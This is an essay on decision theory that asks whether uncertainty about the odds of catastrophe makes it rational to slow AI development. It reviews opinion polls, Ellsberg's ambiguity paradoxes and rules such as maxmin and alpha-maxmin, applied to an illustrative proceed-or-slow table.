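# Does uncertainty about the odds make it rational to slow AI?

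## What do people want when they say AI should slow down?

Most adults in the United States think that artificial intelligence (AI) is developing too fast. Some fear for their jobs, and others fear that AI systems will escape human control and do irreversible damage. Specialists disagree widely about how likely that second outcome is. Whether it makes sense to slow a technology under such uncertainty is a question for decision theory, the branch of philosophy and economics that studies how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Decision theorists have a standard rule for choices with known odds and several competing rules for choices with unknown odds. Before anyone can apply these rules, though, they need to know what people who want AI to slow down are asking for, and polls only partly establish that.

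### The polls

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter were content with the pace. The margin of error was 2.9 points. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too fast".

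Saying that AI is moving "too fast" leaves open what anyone should do about it. A poll of 2,051 adults by CBS News and YouGov on 16–18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, came closer to answering that. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and still more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Yet respondents wanted to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Most thought the country had to develop AI to stay competitive and had to do it faster than China, and there was some optimism about medical discoveries.

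In an earlier Fox News poll, conducted on 12–15 December 2025, 1,001 registered voters chose between a careful approach that manages potential risks to the country and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, with a margin of error of 3 points. This is weaker evidence of support for a slowdown than it looks, because few people will tell an interviewer that they oppose care, and a company that tests its models thoroughly and releases them on schedule could also claim to be careful.

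Americans' support for slowing AI dates back to at least 2023. In August of that year, YouGov surveyed 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. According to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (February 2026), 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". In May, 71% answered "too fast" in a poll by YouGov (2026). In a poll that Gold (2026) covered in mid-September in *The public wants a say in AI development*, the figure was only half of voters.

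Pew's 63% and AP-NORC's 64% are not comparable enough to show that opinion stood still through 2026, despite a run of public warnings from inside the AI industry. Pew recorded 16% as not sure, while nearly everyone in AP-NORC's poll chose one of its three answers. Among those who gave Pew a definite view, about three-quarters said "too quickly".

Opinion is more mixed outside the United States. Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico on 13–15 September 2026: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Spain. Support for a pause ranged from 45% to 51% across the countries, and support for carrying on from 31% to 40%, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the results. In Russia, 59% of the 1,800 adults who answered an online survey on 3–6 November called fears of losing control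 over AI justified, and 31% called them exaggerated, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026). Worry was higher among older Russians, whereas in the AP-NORC poll it was higher among Americans under 30.

*Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI. This does not contradict the other polls, because a person can like a technology and still want it to arrive more slowly. But it is a reason not to assume that opinion in six rich Western countries represents opinion worldwide.

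### The reasons people give

In AP-NORC's poll, roughly eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. The Associated Press interviewed some of the respondents for a story in the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, worried most about job losses, including his own. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, wanted protection for children and privacy, and rejected the argument that America must do whatever China does.

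ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked adults about particular dangers and benefits of AI on 9–13 October 2026, with a full sample of 2,545. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk that AI will hack secure computer systems, 65% that it will eliminate many jobs, 62% that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, and 33% that it will cause human extinction. On benefits, 34% saw a big chance that AI will make everyday tasks easier, 20% that it will make people more productive, and 13% that it will create many new jobs.

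These answers suggest that much of the wish for slower AI has nothing to do with unknown odds. Someone who thinks mass job losses are likely and the gains small can want delay simply because they expect AI to do more harm than good. The choice of decision rule could make a difference for extinction and loss of control, where the harm would be vast and the probability is disputed. It is hard to say how much of the 64% rests on those two risks. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, voters lean towards economic disruption as the greater worry when they have to choose between it and such risks, whereas AP-NORC's respondents, who could rate both as important, put them level.

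The 2023 poll may show that ordinary people are more likely to prefer a precautionary principle, which is roughly a principle of guarding against serious harm before anyone has proved it. Vox quotes Jack Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, as reading the poll that way. But 72% might also favour slowing down if most people had simply weighed the likely effects and judged them bad overall.

### Slower by how much, by whom, at what cost?

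A respondent who says "slow down" might mean three extra months of testing before each release or a twenty-year halt. A few pollsters have offered more specific options. In a September 2026 Opinium poll of British adults, 37% wanted to pause the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards were in place and another 18% wanted to stop development altogether, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Only the first of these policies includes a condition for resuming development.

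It is also unclear who should slow down. Many of the CBS respondents seem to want AI to develop more slowly but still faster than China's, which is coherent only if China slows too or the United States has a large enough lead to give some of it up. If neither were true, some of those respondents would presumably change their minds. Politico's pollsters asked about a version of this trade-off. To Pontiki's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026) reports that in several of the six countries, more respondents accepted than rejected falling behind other nations if that meant moving more safely, but Irtafax notes that nearly half of Donald Trump's voters would rather keep up even at some risk. Americans also disagree about who should oversee AI. Among the Fox News respondents, 28% chose the industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress.

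Support for caution also varies with how pollsters describe the alternative people would be giving up, and those descriptions differ considerably. The comparison below adds an Axios Harris poll from The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), an August 2026 survey in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), and a Napolitan News Service survey of 1,000 registered voters (2026).

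| Source | The cautious answer | The other answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks | Rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% to 20% |
| The Daily Beast, May 2025 | Companies get AI right, even if progress is slower | Rapid progress despite errors | 77% to 23% |
| Rutgers, August 2026 | Strict regulation because of the risks | Minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% to 25% |
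| Irtafax, September 2026, six countries | Pause, since AI is advanced enough already | Continue, for significant benefits | 45–51% to 31–40% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Light regulation is the bigger risk | Strict regulation that might let China lead is the bigger risk | 43% to 33% |

This is not a controlled experiment, because the samples differ and two of the questions concern regulation rather than pace. The top two rows also have no undecided category, while 23% of the Napolitan sample were not sure. Excluding the undecided brings the cautious share to about 70% for Rutgers and 57% for Napolitan, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Caution leads in every row, but by much less where the cautious answer includes a drawback.

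### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

When a third of Americans report a "high risk" of extinction, they are using "risk" in its everyday sense, to mean danger. Decision theorists use **risk** more narrowly, to mean uncertainty in which the probabilities of the outcomes are known or agreed. For example, someone who buys one of the 200 tickets in a raffle with a single prize faces a risk, because everyone agrees that the chance of winning is 1 in 200.

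**Ambiguity** is uncertainty in which we can list the possible outcomes but can't justify a single probability for each. Economists also call it Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk in 1921. For example, someone buying a used car with no service history doesn't know whether the gearbox will last the year. One sensible friend might put the chance of failure at 5% and another at 30%, and the buyer has no way to tell which is right. Many people dislike this position more than a gamble with stated odds, a pattern that the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous.

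**Deep uncertainty** is severe ambiguity, in which the models and sometimes the list of outcomes are also in doubt. A couple starting to save for a newborn's education face something like this. They don't know what the fees will be in twenty years, or whether the degrees and the jobs they lead to will exist in a recognisable form. Theusch, the truck driver, may have meant the same thing when he said of AI to the Associated Press, "I don't know where it's going to land."

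Polls don't distinguish these states well. Politico's respondents could describe the destruction of humanity as almost certain, a substantial risk or a moderate risk, and between 55% and 65% in each country chose one of those. Someone who answered "moderate" might have had in mind a considered 10%, a range from almost nothing to a half, or no number.

### The standard rule

For choices under risk the standard rule is to maximise **expected utility**. The utility of an outcome is a number for how good it is, all things considered, from the chooser's point of view. To find the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

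EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

Here *a* is an option, *s* is a possible state of the world, *p*(*s*) is the probability of that state, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of taking *a* if *s* is the true state. The chooser takes the option with the highest total across all states.

In the earlier car example, the stranger's car might be worth 100 to the buyer if the gearbox lasts and 20 if it fails. A dealer might sell a similar car with a full guarantee, which costs more and so is worth 80 either way. If the chance of failure is 10%, the stranger's car has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92, so it is the better choice. If the chance is 30%, its expected utility is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, so the dealer's car is better. The two are equally good at 25%.

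When the stakes are high, the rule can justify a lot of caution without any appeal to ambiguity. If a breakdown would make the buyer lose a job, so that failure is worth −100 instead of 20, the chance of a breakdown at which the two options tie falls to 10%. A buyer who knows the chance is 15% should then go to the dealer.

The rule needs a probability. If one friend's estimate is 5% and the other's is 30%, then with the original utilities, the stranger's car is the better buy on the first estimate and the worse buy on the second. Defenders of expected utility reply that the buyer should settle on a best guess, say 15%, and act on it. Their critics think the buyer doesn't know enough to justify a single number, and that a sensible buyer may also give some weight to the fact that the odds are unknown. Much of the argument over AI depends on which side is right.

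### Three meanings of "rational"

Calling the wish for slower AI rational could mean that it is *permitted*, meaning that a person can hold it without making a mistake in reasoning. For example, a person can either accept or turn down an even £100 bet on a coin toss without making a mistake. Showing that slowing AI is permitted requires only one defensible decision rule and one reasonable set of beliefs under which slowing is the better choice. The 64% who think AI is moving too fast and the 8% who think it is moving too slowly might then both be reasoning well.

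A much stronger claim is that the preference is rationally *required*, so anyone who lacks it is mistaken. Some preferences are required in this way. If two raffle tickets cost the same, and one offers the same chances at the same prizes plus a chance at an extra prize, anyone who cares about prizes has to prefer it. For slowing AI to be required, it would have to be the better choice under every defensible decision rule and every reasonable set of beliefs. The 8% would then be mistaken, as would most of the quarter who are happy with the present pace.

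The preference might also be a *fit basis for policy*, but being permitted doesn't make it one. Someone who hates flying can reasonably refuse to fly, but that is no reason to close the airports. A government that slows AI imposes the delay on people who never asked for it, including patients who might have gained from faster medical research. It also has to decide how long the delay lasts, whom it binds and how much loss is acceptable, and the view that AI is moving "too fast" isn't enough to settle any of these questions. Officials could have good grounds for a slowdown even if most of its supporters had poor ones. And an elected government has a reason to listen to the 64% simply because they are a majority, whether or not decision theory supports their view.

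## Is it a mistake to prefer known odds to unknown ones?

Many buyers would prefer a car whose odds of failure they know to the used car with no service history, even if those odds are no better than their best guess about the used car. This is **ambiguity aversion**, the preference for a bet with known odds over a similar bet with unknown odds. If it is a mistake, then nobody can defend slowing AI merely by saying that the chance of a catastrophe is unknown. They have to give their best estimate of that chance and argue from that estimate.

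Decision theorists have argued about ambiguity aversion since 1961, mostly using bets on coloured balls drawn from urns. They use urns because they can keep the prizes the same while changing the odds and what the bettor knows about them.

### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg asked readers to imagine two urns, each holding 100 balls. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The second also holds only red and black balls, but the reader doesn't know how many of each, so anywhere from 0 to 100 could be red. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball drawn at random is that colour, and nothing otherwise.

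Most people don't care which colour they bet on, in either urn. But whichever colour they have to bet on, most would rather use the 50–50 urn. No probabilities fit both the preference for red and the preference for black. Someone who thinks each colour is a better bet in the 50–50 urn must think each has less than a 50% chance in the other one, but every ball is red or black, so the two chances have to add up to 100%. Ordinary dislike of risk doesn't explain the choices either, because every bet has the same two possible payoffs.

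Ellsberg's other case uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People choose between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between two bets that each cover two colours.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | exactly 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
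| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | exactly 2/3 |

The commonest pattern is to prefer red to black, and then to prefer black or yellow to red or yellow. To see why no probabilities fit, set the utility of $100 at 1 and of nothing at 0, so that the expected utility of each bet is simply its chance of winning. Preferring red to black means that

*p*(red) > *p*(black)

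and preferring black or yellow to red or yellow means that

*p*(black) + *p*(yellow) > *p*(red) + *p*(yellow).

Subtracting *p*(yellow) from both sides leaves *p*(black) > *p*(red), which contradicts the first preference. The size of the prize makes no difference. A minority of people have the reverse preferences, and they contradict themselves in the same way.

Ellsberg collected these answers by asking people he knew, in what he admitted were "absolutely nonexperimental conditions". Camerer and Weber (1992) report in *Recent Developments in Modeling Preferences* that controlled experiments have since reproduced the pattern many times. In *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) say they think it is ubiquitous in real life as well. Hardly anyone now doubts that people choose this way, so the dispute is about whether they should.

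### The sure-thing principle

The argument that it is a mistake starts from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms chooses as if they had a probability for every state of the world and maximised expected utility with those probabilities. They don't need to be told the odds, and an observer could work out their personal probabilities from the bets they accept.

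As Ellsberg sets them out, the axioms require a person to rank all the options, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They also require a person never to choose an option when another is better whatever happens, and to bet on the same event whether the prize is small or large. (Savage needed a few more axioms to get exact numbers.) Someone can make the usual choices in the three-colour case and still obey all of these. But those choices break the **sure-thing principle**, which requires that if two options give the same outcome in some state, that outcome should not affect which one you prefer.

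To take an example from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, if you prefer prize A to prize B, you should also prefer getting A if it rains tomorrow to getting B if it rains tomorrow. You get nothing either way if it doesn't rain, so that possibility can't be a reason to switch.

Suppose two options differ only if the ball isn't yellow, and you would prefer the first if you learned that it wasn't. If you learned that it was yellow, you wouldn't mind which you had. Since you wouldn't prefer the second option in either case, it seems odd to prefer it before you know which case you are in. Savage thought that no other principle of this kind, except perhaps the axiom about ranking, "finds such ready acceptance".

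In the three-colour table, the bets on red and on black both pay $0 on yellow, while the bets on "red or yellow" and on "black or yellow" both pay $100 on yellow. Without the yellow column, the two pairs of bets are identical. By the sure-thing principle, a person who prefers red to black must also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", but most people don't.

### Why it might be an error

An error theory is more convincing if it explains why so many people make the error. One explanation, which Camerer and Weber take from the psychologists Frisch and Baron, is that people carry over a useful everyday habit of not betting when the other side may know more than they do. The seller of a used car, for example, probably knows more about the gearbox than the buyer. The habit doesn't help with an urn with unknown odds, because there is no seller. But Curley, Yates and Abrams found in 1986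 that people avoided the urn even when they said it couldn't be biased against them. That rules out a simple fear of trickery, though perhaps not a habit that people follow without thinking.

Another argument is that the odds in the mystery urn aren't really unknown. If you have no reason to favour any of the 101 possible mixtures, you can treat them as equally likely and take the average, which gives a 50% chance of red. Expected utility depends only on that average, so the mystery urn should be worth the same as the 50–50 urn.

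Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, reached the same conclusion in a 1961 comment on Ellsberg's paper, using nothing more than a coin. Suppose you have to bet on the mystery urn but may choose the colour. Flip a fair coin, bet on red if it lands heads, and bet on black if it lands tails. If the urn holds *r* red balls, your chance of winning is

½ × *r*/100 + ½ × (100 − *r*)/100 = ½

whatever *r* is. With a coin in your pocket, the mystery urn gives you the same 50% chance as the other one, so it makes no sense to pay to avoid it. Yet many of the people Ellsberg asked still preferred the known urn when it held only 49 balls of the winning colour. If they had been free to pick their colour, they would have been turning down a 50% chance for a 49% one.

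A coin toss also raises a problem for the usual preferences in the three-colour choices. Suppose there are two packages, each of which uses a coin to decide which bet you get. In package A, heads gets you the bet on red and tails gets you the bet on black or yellow. In package B, heads gets you the bet on black and tails gets you the bet on red or yellow. Someone with the usual preferences prefers A's bet however the coin lands. But whichever ball is drawn, each package wins on exactly one side of the coin. Both therefore give a known 50% chance of $100, and it is hard to see what could make one better.

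### When does the coin land?

The main reply to Raiffa depends on whether you flip the coin before or after the ball is drawn. Suppose someone draws the ball first and keeps it hidden, and then you flip. Whatever colour the ball is, you have a 50% chance of betting on it, so the unknown mixture no longer matters. But if you flip first, the coin only determines which of two bets with unknown odds you hold. If it lands heads, you are left with a bet on red from the mystery urn, which is what you wanted to avoid.

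The argument about packages A and B considers the coin and the balls in both orders. Package A looks better if you go through the coin's results first and ask which bet you would then hold. The packages look identical if you go through the balls first and ask how often the coin would give you a winning bet. A person who dislikes unknown odds can avoid the contradiction by denying that the two orders must give the same answer.

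This reply works, but it means treating the two orders differently even though, before anything happens, the coin gives a 50% chance of winning in either one. Anyone who does that is responding to something besides the chance of winning. Defenders of ambiguity aversion will accept this, since they also care how much they know about the bet in front of them. Someone who sees the coin as a fair procedure from start to finish should probably accept Raiffa's hedge. They then have to stick to the coin's result when they would rather not, which raises problems that are part of the question of whether ambiguity-averse people can be exploited.

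Raiffa's hedge also needs a bet on the other colour, and Ellsberg points out that his questions don't let people choose both the colour and the urn freely. Outside the casino, people often have no opposite bet to make. The car buyer would need another car that runs well exactly when the first one breaks down. A country deciding how fast to develop AI would need some project that turns out well exactly when advanced AI turns out badly.

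Raiffa's supporters reply that if you are indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, letting a coin choose between them can't leave you better off than either bet would. The coin-flip bet is worth a 50% chance of winning, so the bet on red must be worth at least that much, even to someone with no coin. Anyone who rejects this argument has to say that choosing randomly between two equally good bets can be better than either one, which isn't a strange view. An investor is safer holding two shares that tend to move in opposite directions than holding either alone, and the coin similarly protects the bettor against a bad mixture of balls. But the investor owns both shares, while the coin flip leaves the bettor with only one of the bets, so people can reasonably disagree about how good the comparison is.

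### Why it might be reasonable

Adding a prize for yellow changes which bet has known odds. Without it, the bet on red wins on exactly 30 balls, and the bet on black wins on anywhere from 0 to 60. With it, the red bet wins on anywhere from 30 to 90 balls, and the black bet wins on exactly 60. This gives somebody who cares about knowing the odds a reason to switch from red to black. The case-by-case argument leaves out this reason because the sure-thing principle treats the yellow column as irrelevant when it pays the same on both bets.

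Ellsberg defended the preference for known odds. He imagined a conservative chooser who has a best guess at the probabilities but can't rule out a range of others. This person acts on the best guess when the stakes are small. When the stakes are large, they also consider how badly an option could do if the guess is wrong, within reason, and they will give up some expected payoff for an option that would do better in that case. Ellsberg's formula for this gives some weight to the best guess and some to the worst reasonable case. A defender of Savage would object that the chooser is counting the bad possibilities twice, since the best guess already includes them at their proper weight. The chooser would answer that the best guess doesn't deserve that much trust.

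Ellsberg wrote that he wasn't trying to judge whether people who prefer known odds are foolish, and that talks with the economist Thomas Schelling had raised questions in his mind about their reasoning. But he saw no obvious reason to think they would do worse in the long run, and he refused to call them irrational, partly because he was one of them. He also noticed that his formula tends to favour familiar courses of action over new ones, even when the familiar course is very risky. And people can be wrong to think they know the odds of carrying on as before. With AI, it isn't obvious that slowing down is the option with known odds.

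Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler went further in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009), arguing that a rational person should be able to justify their beliefs as well as make consistent choices. Savage's axioms require only the consistency, so someone could choose a prior, meaning a starting assignment of probabilities, for no reason and still satisfy them all. When there isn't enough information to support any particular prior, they argued, it can be more rational to admit that than to invent one for the sake of consistency.

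Camerer and Weber give an example with two coins. You have flipped the first thousands of times, and it looks fair. You have flipped the second twice, and it came up heads once and tails once. Your best guess is 50% for both, but you have far more evidence about the first coin, and many people would rather bet on it. A follower of Savage can reply that you still have to choose a bet, even if you refuse to name a prior. That seems right to me, but it doesn't show that you have to base the choice on a single probability.

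### Thin evidence and imprecise credences

Philosophers have a related argument about credence, their word for a degree of belief between 0 and 1. James Joyce and others hold that when the evidence is thin, a rational person's credence should be imprecise, meaning that a set of probability assignments describes it better than any single one. Economists call this a set of priors. In the three-colour case, the set would give red exactly 1/3 and black anything from 0 to 2/3.

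The idea goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who in 1921 separated what the evidence supports from how much evidence there is. A single probability for the next ball reflects only what the evidence supports. Precise beliefs about the mystery urn also require many other probabilities, such as the chance that it holds between 40 and 60 red balls. If all 101 mixtures are equally likely, that chance is 21/101, or about 21%. If somebody filled the urn by flipping a fair coin for each ball, it is about 96%. Both assumptions give a 50% chance of red on the next draw, and nothing in Ellsberg's description supports one over the other. A person with fully precise beliefs must still pick 21%, 96% or some other figure.

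A critic can point out that only the next draw matters for the bet, and that its chance is 50% on either assumption. This is a good reply for the urn, because red and black are symmetrical. It is much weaker for a gearbox, which has no such symmetry, so different ways of treating the possibilities evenly give different chances of failure. Putting probabilities on the probabilities doesn't help either. As Camerer and Weber note, someone who can't give a precise probability may not be able to give a precise spread of probabilities, and the same problem can arise at every further level.

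Imprecise credences have some strange consequences. Suppose a ball from the mystery urn and a fair coin are both hidden, and a friend who has seen them tells you that they "match", meaning either heads and red or tails and black. Before your friend spoke, your credence in heads was exactly ½. Now you know the coin shows heads exactly when the ball is red, so your credence in heads has to be as imprecise as your credence in red. If your friend had said that they didn't match, your credence in heads would have become as imprecise as your credence in black. Either answer makes your credence in heads imprecise, even though you know the coin is fair, and you could have predicted this in advance. The philosopher Roger White raised a puzzle of this kind in 2010. Defenders of imprecise credences reply that you have learned how the coin and the ball are connected, so your view of one should now depend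 on your view of the other. Philosophers still disagree about the puzzle.

Even if credences should be imprecise, it doesn't follow that anyone should prefer known odds. Some of the admissible probabilities for black are below 1/3 and favour the bet on red, while others are above 1/3 and favour the bet on black. Preferring red takes some caution beyond the beliefs themselves, and a bolder person with the same beliefs could choose black.

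### Do people change their minds?

Gilboa has suggested testing whether a choice is irrational by explaining to people what is wrong with it and seeing whether they want to take it back. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried something close to this in 1974. According to Camerer and Weber, 49 students saw the three-colour problem and read two statements before choosing, one explaining the appeal of avoiding unknown odds and the other explaining the sure-thing principle. Most students found the first more compelling, and 80% of the 49 made choices that violate the sure-thing principle. Curley, Yates and Abrams got the same result with slightly different arguments.

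These students read the arguments before they chose, so the result doesn't show how many would have changed their minds. Slovic and Tversky tested that with 29 other people, using a problem by the economist Maurice Allais in which people break the sure-thing principle even though they know all the odds. The participants chose, read an argument against their choice, and chose again. Breaking the principle was still the most common pattern afterwards. But the samples were small and the choices were hypothetical. Camerer and Weber add that a better argument for the principle might have persuaded more people, though it is hard to argue more forcefully without simply pressuring people to conform.

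*When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, offers evidence on the other side. The researchers first asked people which principles they wanted their choices to follow, and 83% said they wanted to follow the sure-thing principle. Three-quarters of those people then violated it. When the researchers pointed out the conflict, 34% of the violators changed their choices, 16% gave up the principle, and about half did neither. But the choices were between lotteries with known odds, so it isn't clear that people would treat Ellsberg's urns the same way.

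Savage reacted differently to the two problems. He broke his own principle when he first met Allais' problem and then convinced himself that he had made an error, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. But Ellsberg lists Savage among those who reconsidered the urn problem and still wanted to violate the principle, at least "when last tested by me". Zappia (2021) writes in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* that Savage kept defending his axioms but was willing to consider a more realistic system.

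All this makes it hard to dismiss ambiguity aversion as a mistake that people would give up if they thought about it. It doesn't prove that the preference is rational, since people still believe many fallacies after hearing them explained.

### Permitted or required?

Nobody has shown that ambiguity aversion is irrational. The choices people usually make violate the sure-thing principle, and no single set of probabilities can fit them. That is a mistake only if everyone must follow the principle, and a person who cares how well they know the odds has an intelligible reason to reject it. Raiffa's coin is a stronger objection. It probably shows that people shouldn't pay to avoid unknown odds when they can hedge them for free, but it doesn't clearly apply when no opposite bet exists. The most serious remaining objection is that someone who violates the principle may be led, over a series of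 choices, to a result they would have rejected at the start.

The case that rationality requires ambiguity aversion is even weaker. The economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson told Ellsberg that they would follow Savage's axioms even with his urns, and the arguments for imprecise credences and against invented priors don't show that they were wrong. So ambiguity aversion is permitted, unless the challenge from repeated choices succeeds. Someone deciding whether to slow AI may count the unknown odds as a separate reason to do so, or may work from a best guess instead.

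## What do rules for unknown probabilities say about slowing AI?

People who count unknown odds as a reason for caution still have to decide how cautious to be. Ellsberg's formula was one rule for deciding this, and statisticians and economists have proposed several others. Most of these rules give the same result as expected utility when there is only one admissible prior. When there are many, the rules can lead to opposite choices, even in a very simple decision about AI.

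### Proceed or slow?

Suppose a country can proceed with advanced AI at today's pace or slow it down, and that advanced AI will turn out to be either controllable or not. The table gives a utility for each combination. These numbers are illustrations that make the rules easy to compare, not estimates.

| | AI is controllable | AI is not controllable |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −200 |
| Slow | 80 | 0 |

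If AI is controllable, slowing lowers the payoff by 20, because new medicines and other benefits arrive later. If it isn't, slowing raises the payoff by 200, because the extra time lets people prevent the catastrophe. This assumption favors slowing, since a real slowdown might fail to prevent a catastrophe or even cause one.

Let *p* be the chance that AI is not controllable. Then

EU(proceed) = (1 − *p*) × 100 + *p* × (−200) = 100 − 300*p*

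EU(slow) = (1 − *p*) × 80 + *p* × 0 = 80 − 80*p*

The two are equal when 220*p* = 20, which makes *p* about 9.1%. Proceeding is better below that figure and slowing is better above it.

Now suppose the evidence shows only that *p* lies between 0.4% and 12%. (How well real forecasts support such a range is a separate question.) Each value in the range is then an admissible prior, and together these values form the set of priors.

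| Chance that AI is not controllable | Proceed | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 98.8 | 79.7 |
| 6.2% (the midpoint) | 81.4 | 75.0 |
| 12% | 64.0 | 70.4 |

A follower of Savage would settle on one probability and maximise expected utility. At the midpoint, proceeding has the higher expected utility, 81.4 against 75.0. The midpoint is an arbitrary choice, but any best guess below 9.1% favours proceeding, including the geometric mean of the two ends, which is about 2.2%.

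The width of the range matters here only because the range includes 9.1%. If it ended at 8%, proceeding would have the higher expected utility on every admissible prior, so every rule that uses the range would favour proceeding.

### Judging each option by its worst case

The simplest rule uses no probabilities at all. **Maximin** means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so the value of an option is

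V(*a*) = the lowest *u*(*a*, *s*) over all states *s*

The worst outcome of proceeding is −200 and the worst outcome of slowing is 0, so maximin favours slowing.

The rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) quotes a 1950 passage in which he wrote that a solution of this kind seems reasonable when the experimenter has no prior or doesn't know it. Its main idea is that a list of states contains no information about how likely they are, so splitting "AI is not controllable" into "not controllable, and Americans notice first" and "not controllable, and somebody else notices first" can't change the choice. The split could change the choice of someone who spread their probability evenly over the states.

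But maximin leaves out far too much information in this example. It would still favour slowing if the chance of losing control were one in a billion, or if proceeding were worth a million instead of 100 when AI is controllable. Someone who knows the chance is between 0.4% and 12% should use that information.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's own rule does use it. **Maxmin expected utility** means working out an option's expected utility on every admissible prior and judging the option by the lowest result:

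V(*a*) = the lowest EU(*a*) over all priors in the set

Proceeding and slowing both score lowest at 12%, the top of the range, where proceeding scores 64 and slowing scores 70.4. So this rule also favours slowing, but by a much smaller margin than maximin does. It would favour proceeding if the top of the range fell to 9%, or if proceeding with controllable AI were worth 108 instead of 100.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) derived the rule from axioms about preferences, much as Savage had derived expected utility. Two of the axioms set it apart. One is certainty-independence, which requires that if you prefer A to B, you still prefer A when a coin toss decides whether you get the option you chose or a sure prize that is the same for both. The standard axiom requires this with any third option in place of the sure prize. Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened it because a risky third option might hedge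 A better than it hedges B, and a sure prize can't hedge either.

The other axiom, uncertainty aversion, is that if you are indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either one. Raiffa's coin toss is such a mixture, and maxmin expected utility ranks it above a bet on either colour from the mystery urn, because the chance of winning either bet could be as low as 0.

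Both options in the AI example do worst on the same prior, so there is nothing to hedge. A person who follows maxmin expected utility therefore chooses exactly as if they were sure the chance was 12%. Bewley (2002) says in *Knightian decision theory. Part I* that people who follow this rule may often behave much like expected utility maximisers, unless they start out equally well off in every state. This makes it hard to tell from someone's support for a slowdown whether they dislike unknown odds or think a catastrophe is fairly likely.

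### Giving the best case some weight

Judging an option only by its lowest expected utility is very pessimistic. **Alpha-maxmin** softens this by averaging the lowest expected utility with the highest. Economists trace the idea to Leonid Hurwicz, who proposed it around 1950 for choices with no probabilities. The weight on the lowest figure is α, a number from 0 to 1:

V(*a*) = α × (lowest EU) + (1 − α) × (highest EU)

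When α is 1, this is maxmin expected utility. The rule requires certainty-independence but not uncertainty aversion, so it can also describe people who like unknown odds. The chance of winning a bet on red from the mystery urn could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet is worth 1 − α to someone who values a sure win at 1. A bet on the 50–50 urn is worth ½, so that person prefers the known urn only if α is above ½.

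In the AI example, proceeding is worth 98.8 − 34.8α and slowing is worth 79.7 − 9.3α, so slowing is better when α is above about 0.75. An ambiguity-averse person with an α of 0.6 would therefore still want to proceed. They would choose as though the chance of losing control were about 7.4%.

Farber (2012), a law professor, recommended this rule to regulators in *Uncertainty* under the name "α-precautionary principle". He thought officials could apply it by identifying the best and worst cases plausible enough to consider and deciding how pessimistic to be in weighing one against the other.

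Farber found that the rule supports strong action on climate change even for an optimist. If the worst case is a loss of $1,000 trillion and gets a weight of only 1%, and the best case is a gain of $1 trillion from a warmer world, doing nothing still costs about $9 trillion. He thought the rule would justify some care with nanotechnology research but probably not holding it back, because the best case is so good. Advanced AI has a best case like nanotechnology's and a worst case at least as bad as climate change's.

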